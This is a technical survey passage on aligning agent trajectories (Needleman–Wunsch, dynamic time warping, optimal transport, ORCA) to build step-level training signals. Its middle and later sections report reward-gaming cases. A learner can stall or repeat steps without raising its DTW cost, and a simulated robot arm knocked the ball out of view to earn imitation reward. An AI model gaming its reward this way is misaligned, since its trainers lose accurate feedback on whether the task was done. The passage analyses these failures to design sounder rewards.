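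A language model can judge the doubtful cases. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) combines several answers to one question. It first finds the passages they share word for word, using Needleman–Wunsch matching on whole words instead of the characters of a protein sequence. A model then decides whether the passages in between have the same meaning. This reduced the use of model judges by more than 80% compared with other methods. In a biography task, however, 28.0% of the shared passages contained only function words such as "the" and "of". Routine moves in agent runs could similarly produce many exact matches that give little evidence that the agents were in the same situation.

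A better similarity score can't fix a matching that has the wrong structure. For example, an agent can check two shops in either order, but if two agents check them in opposite orders, an order-preserving rule can match only one of the checks. *M^3-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that can make several tool calls in one step, treats the calls within a step as an unordered set. It leaves missing calls unmatched and still gives credit for correct ones.

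One-to-one pairing can also be too strict, for instance when one agent does in a single command what another does in two. *ELASTIC* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in matching recorded soccer events, such as passes, to moments in tracking data. It extends Needleman–Wunsch matching to allow repeated matches, and it scores a match as zero if the player named in the event isn't associated with the ball at that moment, regardless of other evidence. A similar rule for agents could prevent a match when one is holding a clean mug and the other a dirty one, provided the records show the difference.

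### Labelling the differences

Gap-penalised matching is useful partly because people can read the result. *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses it to evaluate how well language models explain chemical reactions. The main test set contains 196 reactions with 858 steps, checked by experts. Each step has a type and an intermediate molecule. The algorithm matches the model's steps to the reference steps, with a mild penalty for pairing steps of different types and a fixed penalty for each gap. It gives every step one of four tags.

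With the preferred mug run as the reference and actions as types, the tags would be:

| Action | Tag with $g$ below 0.5 | Tag with $g$ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| go to table, take mug | match | match |
| wash mug | skip_gold (missing) | type_mismatch |
| look around | extra | type_mismatch |
| look around | extra | extra |
| go to shelf, place mug | match | match |

The version with the low gap cost explains the failure better because it shows washing as a missing step. But the low gap cost also removed the comparison between washing and looking around from training. A trainer may therefore want one gap cost for diagnosing failures and another for choosing training pairs.

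Xu and Zhang break ties by preferring the matching with the higher exact score, then the higher partial score, then fewer mismatches, then fewer gaps. At $g = 0.5$, these rules would leave all three odd steps unmatched. At a higher gap cost, they wouldn't determine which "look around" to match with "wash mug", because the two options tie on all four criteria.

Two steps can be tagged "match" even when their results differ, as with the dirty mug on the shelf. Xu and Zhang address this by giving full credit only when both the step type and the intermediate molecule are correct. GPT-5.5 scored 66.6 out of 100 for step types, but 42.6 when the molecules also had to match exactly.

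The tags are also less reliable for preference pairs than for chemistry, where an expert-checked mechanism is the standard of correctness. A preferred run is only better than its partner and may contain unnecessary steps. For example, if the mug had been clean from the start, the tag "missing: wash mug" would be wrong.

### Multi-level preference optimisation

Truong and colleagues use similarity to match steps for training. Their agent has a planner that chooses an action and a tool at each turn, and a memory that stores earlier reasoning and results. For step $i$ of the preferred run and step $j$ of the rejected run, the similarity is

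$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \mathbf{1}[a_i^+ = a_j^-] + \mathbf{1}[k_i^+ = k_j^-] + J(m_i^+, m_j^-)$$

The first term adds one point if the actions $a$ are identical, and the second adds one if the tools $k$ are identical. The third, $J$, is the Jaccard overlap of the memories $m$, which is at most 1, so the maximum score is 3.

Truong and colleagues match each preferred step to the most similar rejected step, but the matches may not move backwards through the rejected run. A filter then keeps at most as many pairs as the shorter run has steps. They describe this as dynamic programming, but it has no cost for gaps. When the preferred run is shorter, each of its steps can keep its match, however poor. Two preferred steps can also match the same rejected step, so the initial matching isn't strictly one-to-one.

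In the mug example, suppose that each agent's memory consists of the task and its earlier actions, with each entry counted as one item. The rule then produces these pairs:

| Preferred step | Partner | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| go to table | go to table | 3.00 |
| take mug | take mug | 3.00 |
| wash mug | first "look around" | 1.00 |
| go to shelf | go to shelf | 2.60 |
| place mug | place mug | 2.67 |

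The memory term correctly breaks the tie between the two "look around" steps, since only the first has the same history as "wash mug". But the rule scores placing a clean mug and placing a dirty one as far more similar than "wash mug" and "look around", even though only the second pair is directly comparable. Two of the rule's three terms give identical choices a higher score, but the same-history condition depends only on what came before the choice.

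The loss averages a separate DPO comparison over the matched pairs:

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{(i,j)\in A} \log p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \sigma\left( \beta \ell_i^+ - \beta \ell_j^- \right)$$

This omits the residual partition term whenever the histories differ. The full method adds whole-run DPO with equal weight, so an unmatched step, such as the second "look around", still affects training.

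Truong and colleagues also want to stop common, easy decisions from dominating the rare, difficult ones. They multiply each comparison by a focal weight:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{(i,j)\in A} (1 - p_{ij})^{\kappa} \log p_{ij}$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this is the previous loss, and a pair the model ranks correctly with 50% probability has five times as much influence on the gradient as a pair at 90%. With $\kappa = 2$, the value they chose, the pair at 50% has about 100 times as much influence. They apply the same focal weighting to the whole-run loss.

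### How much the matching contributes

Truong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions that require several searches (Bamboogle and 2Wiki), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and competition mathematics (AIME24). The table gives accuracy in per cent. Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that applies a run's final reward to every step in the run.

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
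|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Whole-run DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| With matched steps and focal weighting | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |

Adding the matched loss improved every score by more than 13 points. On AIME24, which has only 30 problems, the gain was four more correct answers, and focal weighting added another two. The gains on the larger tests are less likely to be due to chance, but the table has no error margins for repeated training runs.

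The experiment is a weak test of the matching rule because training runs had at most three turns. Two runs of three steps allow only ten ways to assign partners without moving backwards. During evaluation, the agent could take up to ten turns, and limiting it to three lowered the fully trained agent's score on Bamboogle from 81.6% to 60.8%. The results therefore show that an agent trained on short runs can do well on longer ones, but not that the rule can match long runs correctly.

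Truong and colleagues tested no other matching rule. Comparing their rule with pairing steps by position, or even at random, would show whether similarity matters or whether any loss over individual steps would have helped.

This control is especially important because they report a $\beta$ of 0.001. If the matched loss uses the same value, as their formulas imply, even a difference of 100 between two log-ratios raises $p_{ij}$ only from 0.50 to 0.525. Each pair's influence on the gradient then stays close to its starting value, so which partner a step has matters little. When two runs have the same length and every step has its own partner, the matched loss would push the model in almost the same direction as whole-run DPO. That makes a 14-point gain on Bamboogle hard to explain.

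The benefit of focal weighting is puzzling for the same reason. A change from 0.50 to 0.525 lowers the focal weight only from 0.25 to about 0.23, so the weight hardly separates easy pairs from difficult ones. Yet lowering $\kappa$ from 2 to 1 reduced the Bamboogle score to 78.4%, and raising $\kappa$ to 5 reduced it to 75.2%, slightly below the result without focal weighting.

Changing the balance between the two losses had even larger effects. Halving the weight of the matched loss reduced the Bamboogle score from 81.6% to 67.2%, and halving the weight of whole-run DPO reduced it to 72.8%. Truong and colleagues take the larger drop as evidence that step-level supervision matters more. Such large changes from modest adjustments could also mean that results vary considerably between training runs. Repeating runs with the same settings would show whether they do.

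## Time warping

Gap-penalised matching leaves surplus steps unmatched. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches them to steps that already have a match, as if one agent had taken longer over the same stage of the task. The method comes from speech recognition, where two people can say the same word at different speeds. Two recent studies use it to train language models, one on customer conversations and one on medical reasoning. Both compare the model's output with a reference to imitate, whereas a preference pair contrasts a good run with a bad one.

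### Warping paths

DTW describes a matching as a path, a list of pairs $(i,j)$ that each match step $i$ of the preferred run with step $j$ of the rejected run. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025), which uses DTW to keep robots on a planned course, gives the usual rules. The boundary rule requires the path to begin with the first steps of both runs and end with the last steps of both. The monotonicity rule prevents either index from decreasing. The step-size rule requires each move to raise one index or both by exactly 1, so the path can't skip a step.

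Each pair has a cost $c(i,j)$, and DTW finds the path with the lowest total. If $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ steps with the first $j$ steps, then

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,\,j-1),\; D(i-1,\,j),\; D(i,\,j-1)\}$$

The table starts from $D(0,0) = 0$, and all other entries in row 0 and column 0 are infinite. The recurrence resembles the one for gap-penalised matching, but a move that advances only one run adds the cost of another match instead of a gap cost.

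With a cost of 0 for identical actions and 1 for different ones, the mug example gives:

| | go to table | take mug | look around | look around | go to shelf | place mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **go to table** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **take mug** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **wash mug** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **go to shelf** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **place mug** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

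The total is 2, and three paths reach it. All three match the four actions that the runs share, but they give the "look around" steps different partners:

| Path | Partner of the first "look around" | Partner of the second "look around" |
|---|---|---|
| A | wash mug | go to shelf |
| B | take mug | wash mug |
| C | wash mug | wash mug |

Paths A and C include the useful comparison between "wash mug" and the first "look around", but path B does not. As with gap-penalised matching, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties.

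DTW's lack of gaps also matters when a run omits a step. Suppose the rejected agent had taken the mug straight to the shelf. With the earlier scores for identical and different actions, gap-penalised matching would leave "wash mug" unmatched whatever the gap penalty, correctly showing that the step is missing. DTW has to match it with either "take mug" or the rejected agent's "go to shelf", and either match adds 1 to the DTW distance. Matching it with "go to shelf" is a fair comparison, because both agents had just picked up the dirty mug, but matching it with "take mug" compares different stages of the task.

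### When repetition costs nothing

If the rejected agent repeats "go to shelf" ten more times, DTW matches every repeat with the preferred run's single "go to shelf", so the total stays at 2, while the edit distance rises from 2 to 12. An agent trained only to keep its DTW distance low could therefore repeat actions from the preferred run indefinitely. Ten more "look around" steps would add 10 to the total, because the preferred run has no "look around" step.

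*Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (Jain, 2019) proves that two sequences have a DTW distance of zero exactly when they become identical after each run of consecutive repeats is collapsed into one element. It also proves that repeating elements never brings a sequence closer to another one. An agent that loiters by repeating steps therefore can't lower its trajectory's distance to another trajectory, though the distance may stay the same.

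That guarantee fails if the trainer divides the total by the number of pairs in the path. In the mug example, the average cost is 2/6, or 0.33. Ten more "go to shelf" steps lower it to 2/16, or 0.13, so the useless repeats make the runs look more alike. Dividing by the length of the reference avoids this, because the agent can't change that number.

DTW also violates the triangle inequality, so two runs can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. For example, one agent waits ten times, another searches ten times, and a third waits once and then searches once. The third run has a distance of 1 from each of the others, but the distance between those two is 10. A trainer therefore can't assume that two runs close to the same reference are alike.

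Jain's remedy is to collapse repeats before matching. In his tests on time-series classification, this left error rates practically unchanged and often saved time and storage. In the mug example, the two "look around" steps would become one, and the only lowest-cost path would match it with "wash mug". For agents, however, repeating a command, such as "next page" on a website, can do something new each time. Collapsing also removes evidence of loitering, so a trainer who wants to discourage loitering must still penalise length separately.

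### Bands, penalties and soft minimums

The most common restriction on DTW is the Sakoe–Chiba band, which allows a pair only if $|i-j| \le w$. It prevents extreme matches and saves computing time, but it suits runs of similar length. Herrmann and Webb (2021) point out in *Amercing* that no valid path exists if $w$ is smaller than the difference in length. The ALFWorld runs of 14 and 50 turns would need a band of at least 36, which still allows 609 of the 700 possible pairs. A band around the straight line from the table's start corner to its end corner would be more useful.

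Another variant, weighted DTW, multiplies the cost of a pair by a factor that grows with its distance from the diagonal. This doesn't stop free repetition, since a cost of zero stays zero. Herrmann and Webb therefore add a fixed penalty $\omega$ for every move that advances only one run. Ten more "go to shelf" steps add $10\omega$. A surplus "look around" adds $1 + \omega$, because it also differs from its partner. A basic gap cost would be the same for both kinds of surplus step. The penalty doesn't resolve the tie in the mug example, because each of the three paths contains one such move. The trainer also has to scale $\omega$ to the other costs.

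Soft-DTW, which Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, introduced, considers every valid path instead of only the cheapest. It replaces the minimum in the recurrence with a smooth version:

$$\min\nolimits_\epsilon(x,y,z) = -\epsilon \log\left( e^{-x/\epsilon} + e^{-y/\epsilon} + e^{-z/\epsilon} \right)$$

The temperature $\epsilon$ controls how much weight higher-cost paths receive, and the result approaches ordinary DTW as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. The mug example has 681 valid paths, but the recurrence covers them all without listing them. The gradient of the result with respect to the pair costs gives each pair a weight equal to the share of the total path weight that passes through it. At a very low temperature, the three tied paths share the weight equally. "Wash mug" then has a weight of 2/3 with each "look around", and the two doubtful pairs in paths A and B have a weight of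 1/3 each. The useful comparison no longer depends on tie-breaking, but the doubtful ones always receive some weight.

*Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) shows that soft-DTW, when used as a loss, can be negative and that a sequence's closest match may not be itself. The paper corrects both faults by subtracting half of each sequence's soft-DTW score with itself from the score between the two sequences. *Soft-MSM* (2026) argues that such faults also make the score hard to interpret as a measure of difference.

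### TRACER and simulated customers

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses DTW to train a model that plays the customer in conversations with a company's chatbot. Developers can test or train chatbots on simulated customers that behave like real ones. The training data are real conversations of 3 to 15 turns. An AI model labelled each customer turn with an intent level from 0 (the customer has left) to 5 (the customer has given contact details).

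After learning to imitate real customers, the model holds whole conversations with a fixed chatbot. Each is compared with the real conversation of the customer the model is simulating. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches the two sequences of intent levels, and the distance between two matched turns is the difference between their levels. If the real customer's levels are 3, 4, 5 and the simulated customer's are 3, 3, 4, 5, the total distance is zero, because the simulated customer only stayed at level 3 for one extra turn.

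Chen and colleagues penalise length separately, so that the model can't gain from conversations that are much too short or too long. With their default settings, the trajectory reward is

$$R_{\text{traj}} = \eta \exp\left( -\frac{D + |T' - T|}{T} \right)$$

Here $D$ is the DTW cost, $T$ is the length of the real conversation and $T'$ is the length of the simulated one. One extra turn reduces the reward as much as an error of one intent level. In the example, the reward is 0.72, and a simulated customer who stayed at level 3 for another nine turns would get 0.04. Without the length term, both conversations would score 1.

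The factor $\eta$ penalizes nearly constant intent levels, a safe guess that Chen and colleagues found the model tended to make. For a real conversation with levels 2, 3, 4, a constant 3 has a total distance of only 2 and a reward of 0.51. They set $\eta$ to 1 by default and to 0.2 when the simulated levels are too flat, which would reduce that reward to 0.10.

Robot navigation research uses a similar exponential score to compare a robot's path with a reference. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes a stricter version that gives zero to any run that ends too far from the goal. Without such a rule, the rejected mug run would score $e^{-2/5}$, or 0.67, despite leaving a dirty mug on the shelf. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related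 failure, in which an agent stuck partway earns the same DTW reward as one that finishes. TRACER's trajectory reward makes up only 30% of the total, with 50% for matching the real customer's final intent and 20% for correct formatting.

### Turn-level credit in TRACER

The same matching also adjusts how strongly training affects each turn. Each simulated turn has a deviation $d_t$, its average difference in intent from the real turns matched with it. A discounted sum then includes the deviations that follow:

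$$c_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T'-t} 0.4^k\, d_{t+k}$$

TRACER uses GRPO, so each conversation gets an advantage $A$ that is positive if its reward is above the average of its group and negative if it is below. Ordinary GRPO applies $A$ equally to every turn. TRACER multiplies it by

$$w_t = 1 - 0.2\,\text{sign}(A)\tanh(0.5\,c_t)$$

Turns that deviate or shortly precede a deviation get less credit in a good conversation and more blame in a bad one. The weight stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so it never turns credit into blame.

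Applied to the rejected mug run, with the preferred run as the reference and a negative advantage, the formulas give:

| Step | Deviation $d_t$ | Discounted sum $c_t$ | Weight of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to table | 0 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| take mug | 0 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| look around | 1 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| look around | 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| go to shelf | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| place mug | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

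All three tied paths produce these numbers. The harmless first "look around" gets the most blame, and the steps that carry and place the dirty mug get the least. This happens because only the text of the actions is compared. TRACER compares intent levels, which are closer to a description of the customer's situation. A similar comparison for the mug task would include whether the mug was clean, and the last two steps would also deviate.

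### What the TRACER experiments show

The 7-billion-parameter version of TRACER reproduced the real rate of conversion (customers giving their contact details) almost exactly, at 50.5% compared with 51.2%. Its F1 score for predicting which customers would convert, which balances missed conversions against false ones, was 79.6. The best of the other simulators scored 68.2. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method from this model and a 4-billion-parameter one:

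| Version | 7B accuracy | 7B F1 | 4B accuracy | 4B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.0 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| No turn-level credit | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Turn-by-turn matching instead of DTW | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| No trajectory reward | 77.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| No multi-turn reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 75.3 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | 57.6 | 33.2 | 59.0 | 38.1 |

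Dynamic time warping (DTW) was more accurate than matching turns by position with both models, by 1.3 and 2.1 points. Most of the improvement over imitation came from reinforcement learning in general. With the larger model, a trajectory reward based on matching turns by position was hardly better than no trajectory reward.

The averages cover five rounds of evaluation of the same trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The tests of other settings for turn-level credit give some idea of that variation, since each required training a separate model. Accuracy ranged from 78.4% to 79.8%, a spread about as large as DTW's advantage in the 7-billion-parameter model. Five of the eight settings were slightly less accurate than the model without turn-level credit. All eight came closer than that model to the real conversion rates within groups of similar customers,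 which is better evidence that turn-level credit helps.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the method might also suit tool use and web navigation, given a suitable way to measure deviation. Customer intent fits on a six-level scale, but an agent's commands have no natural order. Robot motions are easier to compare because the distance between positions can be measured. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, use DTW to find similar movements performed at different speeds. They combine this with a model's image and text features in a score that correlates with the model's success at robot tasks. The correlation stayed positive when they varied the warping.

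### DTW and gap matching in medical reasoning

*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* compares DTW directly with Needleman–Wunsch matching. The study trains a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images, such as whether a heart is enlarged. Other AI models wrote the reference chains of reasoning, and a separate model checked each step.

The training converts each sentence of the model's reasoning and of the reference into an embedding. DTW matches the two sequences by minimizing the total distance $D$ between matched embeddings. The reward is $e^{-D/m}$, where $m$ is the number of reference steps. There is no separate length penalty, but repetition is less of a problem than with exact actions because two sentences rarely have identical embeddings, so most extra sentences increase $D$.

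The Needleman–Wunsch reward uses the affine gap costs described earlier. It scores pairs by the similarity of their embeddings and subtracts a penalty when the similarity is below a threshold. All four versions also reward correct formatting and a final answer that exactly matches the reference. The table gives accuracy on six sets of questions.

| Test | Exact match only | With Needleman–Wunsch | With DTW | With both |
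|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-VQA | 0.664 | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.613 | 0.630 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| RAD-VQA | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.676 | 0.667 |
| SLAKE-VQA | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.817 | 0.798 |
| VQA-MED | 0.717 | 0.740 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| OmniMed-VQA | 0.522 | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.554 |
| Mean | 0.659 | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.676 |

DTW raised mean accuracy by 3 percentage points over exact match alone, compared with 1.3 for Needleman–Wunsch. DTW did better than Needleman–Wunsch on five of the six tests, but SLAKE-VQA accounts for about half of its average lead. Needleman–Wunsch was slightly better on the sixth, VQA-MED.

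DTW may suit this task because writers divide the same reasoning into sentences differently. If the model uses two sentences where the reference uses one, DTW can match both to it, while Needleman–Wunsch has to leave one unmatched. The reference chains also contain redundant sentences. For example, one chain describes the same scan twice and repeats a sentence about bright lesions word for word. Needleman–Wunsch would leave some of these sentences unmatched if the model's answer were concise, even if the answer omitted nothing important.

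The comparison doesn't show that DTW is better in general, because Needleman–Wunsch has more settings to tune, including the similarity threshold, the mismatch penalty and two gap costs, and might have matched DTW with different values. Using both rewards was worse than using DTW alone, possibly because the correct answer then made up a smaller share of the total reward. Either reward can penalise sound reasoning that reaches the answer by a different route from the reference.

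### From a reference to a preference pair

In both studies, the matching helps produce a reward, and reinforcement learning then compares the rewards of several runs from the same prompt. DPO never compares the matched steps with each other, so the residual partition term doesn't arise. A poor match makes the reward less accurate, and in TRACER it also shifts some credit between turns. By contrast, applying DPO to each match in a preference pair treats one action as better than the other.

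DTW looks for the most similar steps, not for different actions taken at the same history, so it isn't designed to find pairs for which that claim makes sense. In the mug example, four of the six pairs in each path match identical actions. If the program chooses path B, one of the other two pairs would teach the agent that "take mug" is better than "look around", although both agents took the mug and the rejected agent looked around only afterwards.

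Large differences in length make this worse. For the ALFWorld runs of 14 and 50 turns, DTW would produce at least 50 pairs, because it would have to match every step of the failed run, including the wandering ones, to one of the 14 steps in the successful run. Few of those pairs could share a history. Truong and colleagues' rule avoids part of this problem because it can leave rejected steps unmatched.

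A trainer could make DTW's matches more comparable by including recent history in the distance between steps. Pathak and colleagues use a similar method when a disturbance pushes a robot off course. Their controller compares the robot's last several positions with stretches of the planned path, searching only forwards from the last matched point. In the mug example, comparing the last three actions instead of one would distinguish placing the mug after washing it from placing it after looking around. However, such a window would leave out a wash that happened much earlier, as an agent's short memory would.

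## Optimal transport

Optimal transport can split a step, matching part of it with one step of the other run and part with another, whereas gap-penalised matching and time warping pair whole steps. A common picture is moving sand from one set of piles to another with as little work as possible. Each step is a pile, and the more two steps differ, the more work it takes to move sand between them.

### Transport plans and their marginals

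In the usual setup, the steps of each run share a total weight of 1 equally, so each step weighs $1/N$ in the preferred run and $1/M$ in the rejected one. A transport plan $\Gamma$ is a table in which $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight that preferred step $i$ shares with rejected step $j$. Its marginals are the row and column totals, and they must equal the weights of the steps. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost:

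$$\min_{\Gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} c(i,j)\,\Gamma_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_{j} \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}, \quad \sum_{i} \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}$$

In the mug example, the weights are 1/5 and 1/6. With a cost of 0 for identical actions and 1 for different ones, an optimal plan is:

| | go to table | take mug | look around | look around | go to shelf | place mug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
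| **go to table** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| **take mug** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| **wash mug** | 0 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| **go to shelf** | 0 | 0 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/5 |
| **place mug** | 0 | 0 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| **Total** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The four shared actions match at zero cost, but each rejected step can receive only 1/6 of the weight. The remaining 1/30 of each shared preferred step has to go to "look around", even though actions such as "take mug" are unrelated to it. This happens only because the runs differ in length. The four remainders and the 1/5 from "wash mug" bring the total cost to 1/3.

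The optimal plan isn't unique. For example, "wash mug" could send 1/6 to one "look around" and only 1/30 to the other, with the shared actions filling the rest of the second column, at the same total cost. Entropic regularisation removes such ties by adding $\epsilon \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij}$ to the cost, which favours plans that spread weight evenly. The best plan is then unique, and the Sinkhorn algorithm can approximate it quickly by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the result approaches the plan above. A large $\epsilon$ spreads more weight to steps that don't match. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, more than 99.9% of each shared rejected step's weight still goes to its identical partner, but at 0.5 only about 61% does. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn et al., 2026) recommends choosing $\epsilon$ on the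 same scale as typical costs, since a very small value makes the algorithm slow and numerically fragile.

### What plain transport ignores

Suppose an agent performs the five steps of the preferred mug run in a different order. It takes the dirty mug to the shelf, places it there, and then washes it. The transport cost between this run and the original is 0, because both contain the same actions with the same weights. Edit distance and DTW would both give 2. Zhu and colleagues call this view of a run a "bag of states", since it records what occurred but not when.

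*ReCAPA* (2026), a method for correcting agents' errors, treats insensitivity to step order as an advantage. It uses entropic transport to compare a whole trajectory with the task prompt, so locally misordered steps have little influence on the training signal. That may work for checking whether the agent stayed on topic, but it is a poor fit for tasks like the mug example, where washing the mug helps only if the agent does it before placing the mug.

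Transport handles repetition better than DTW. If the rejected agent repeats "go to shelf" ten more times, the DTW distance stays at 2, but the transport cost rises from 0.33 to 0.61. The preferred run's single "go to shelf" has a weight of only 1/5, so some of the repeats' weight must be matched to other steps.

Two variants relax the rule that all weight must find a partner. Partial transport moves only a chosen share of the total. With a share of 2/3, it would match the four common actions in the mug example at no cost and leave washing and looking around unmatched, much as a low gap cost did. Unbalanced transport lets the marginals depart from the intended weights $p_i$ and $q_j$ for a price:

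$$\min_{\Gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} c(i,j)\,\Gamma_{ij} + \lambda \Big[ \text{KL}(\text{row totals} \,\|\, p) + \text{KL}(\text{column totals} \,\|\, q) \Big]$$

The KL terms are zero when the totals equal the intended weights and grow as the totals move away from them. A small $\lambda$ puts only a small penalty on dropping steps that have no good match, and a very large one restores ordinary transport.

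### Rewards from a transport plan

Robotics researchers used transport plans to create rewards well before anyone applied them to language models' preference data. A robot often has a video of an expert but no reward for its own attempts. The trainer computes a plan between the attempt and the expert's run, then charges each step of the attempt for the differences from its partners:

$$r_j = -\sum_{i} c(i,j)\,\Gamma_{ij}$$

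If the preferred mug run is used as the expert, each "look around" in the rejected run gets −1/6 and every other step gets 0. The step that put the dirty mug on the shelf is therefore not penalized, as with DTW on the text of actions. Robotics work usually compares camera images or physical states, which could show that the mug is dirty.

Better observations don't entirely remove the problem. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a basketball and drop it in a basket. When it was rewarded for matching the whole demonstration, the arm swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket. This earned more reward than clumsy attempts to lift the ball, because the later images looked enough like the expert's. The same method quickly learned to grasp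 the ball when the rewards covered only the opening of the demonstration.

To fix this, they give later rewards little weight until the robot can reproduce the earlier steps. This outperformed the other methods they tested on nine tasks. A language agent could fail similarly by skipping the washing and still collecting rewards for carrying and placing the mug.

### Order and coverage

Huey and colleagues examine why step-by-step rewards fail when an expert and a learner work at different speeds. As a counterexample to optimal transport, they use a small grid world where one learner visits the demonstrated locations in the right order and another visits them in reverse. Both get the same reward because optimal transport ignores the order of steps, which is also why the reordered mug run has zero transport cost.

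DTW distinguishes these two learners, but it allows the stalling mentioned earlier. In their counterexample to DTW, a learner that stops at the second location gets the same reward as one that completes the route. For a simpler case, suppose an expert video shows a robot at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and the learner can move only one position per frame. A learner that goes all the way passes through 2, 3 and 4, whose distances from the expert positions they are paired with total at least 4. A learner that stays at position 1 matches exactly until the last frame, which DTW has to pair with position 5, also at a distance of 4. If the expert's last position were 6, stopping at 1 would give a smaller total distance than finishing.

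TemporalOT is a version of transport that allows matches only between steps at similar positions in the two runs. A window of one step would raise the cost of the reordered mug run from 0 to 0.4. But the window relies on both agents progressing at a similar speed. In a third counterexample, TemporalOT gives a higher reward to a learner that lingers at the early locations and runs out of time than to one that finishes promptly.

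The remedy, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), rewards the learner for reaching every demonstrated subgoal in order. It turns the distance between learner frame $t$ and demonstration frame $j$ into a score $P_j(t) = e^{-\lambda d(t,j)}$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The coverage $C_j(t)$ measures how well the learner has completed the first $j$ subgoals by time $t$:

$$C_j(t) = \max\big\{\, C_j(t-1),\;\; P_j(t)\, C_{j-1}(t) \,\big\}$$

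The first option keeps the coverage already achieved. The second multiplies coverage of the previous subgoals by how well the current frame matches the next one, so a missed subgoal lowers every later score. The reward at time $t$ is $P_K(t)\,C_{K-1}(t)$, where $K$ is the number of demonstration frames. The learner earns this reward only while it occupies the last subgoal, which encourages it to get there quickly and stay.

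If each action in the preferred mug run counts as a subgoal and any two different actions are at distance 1, the preferred run ends with a reward of 1. When $\lambda = 1$, the rejected run ends with 0.37 because it never includes the washing. The reordered run also reaches at most 0.37 because its washing comes too late. Unlike the transport reward, this reward lowers the score of "place mug" itself.

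Huey and colleagues tested the rewards on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a single video for each. They kept the first fifth of the video at normal speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The table gives average returns as a fraction of the expert's:

| Reward | Average return |
|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 |
| Transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Hand-written subgoal counter | 0.16 |
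| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 |
| ORCA | 0.50 |

The subgoal counter advances to the next demonstration frame once the learner is close enough to the current one. It outperformed all three matching rules, which suggests that requiring progress through the subgoals matters more than finding the optimal matching.

Full ORCA spends the first half of training on TemporalOT rewards. This pretraining made little difference to the average above, but with videos at normal speed it raised the return from 0.33 to 0.57. Without pretraining, a robot that had to push a bottle with a stick used its arm instead, because the partial credit for being near the stick was enough to make skipping it worthwhile. On four arm-movement tasks for a simulated humanoid, where TemporalOT almost always failed, pretraining lowered ORCA's average return from 62.9 to 43.3, compared with 6.55 for TemporalOT alone.

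ORCA is harder to apply to preference pairs because it requires every step of the reference, in order. If the mug had been clean, ORCA would still penalise an agent for not washing it.

### Whether a nearest-step rule does as well

A transport plan takes all the steps of both runs into account. A much simpler reward uses only each step's distance to the most similar step of the expert's run. In the mug example, this also penalises only the two "look around" steps, both equally. The two rules differ when an agent repeats itself. An agent that only did "go to table" six times would have a perfect nearest-step score but a transport cost of 0.8.

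*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares these rewards with TemporalOT and with a segment rule, which divides the expert's run into as many consecutive segments as the learner's run has steps. For each learner state, the rule finds the nearest expert state in the corresponding segment. When the runs are equally long, it compares them position by position.

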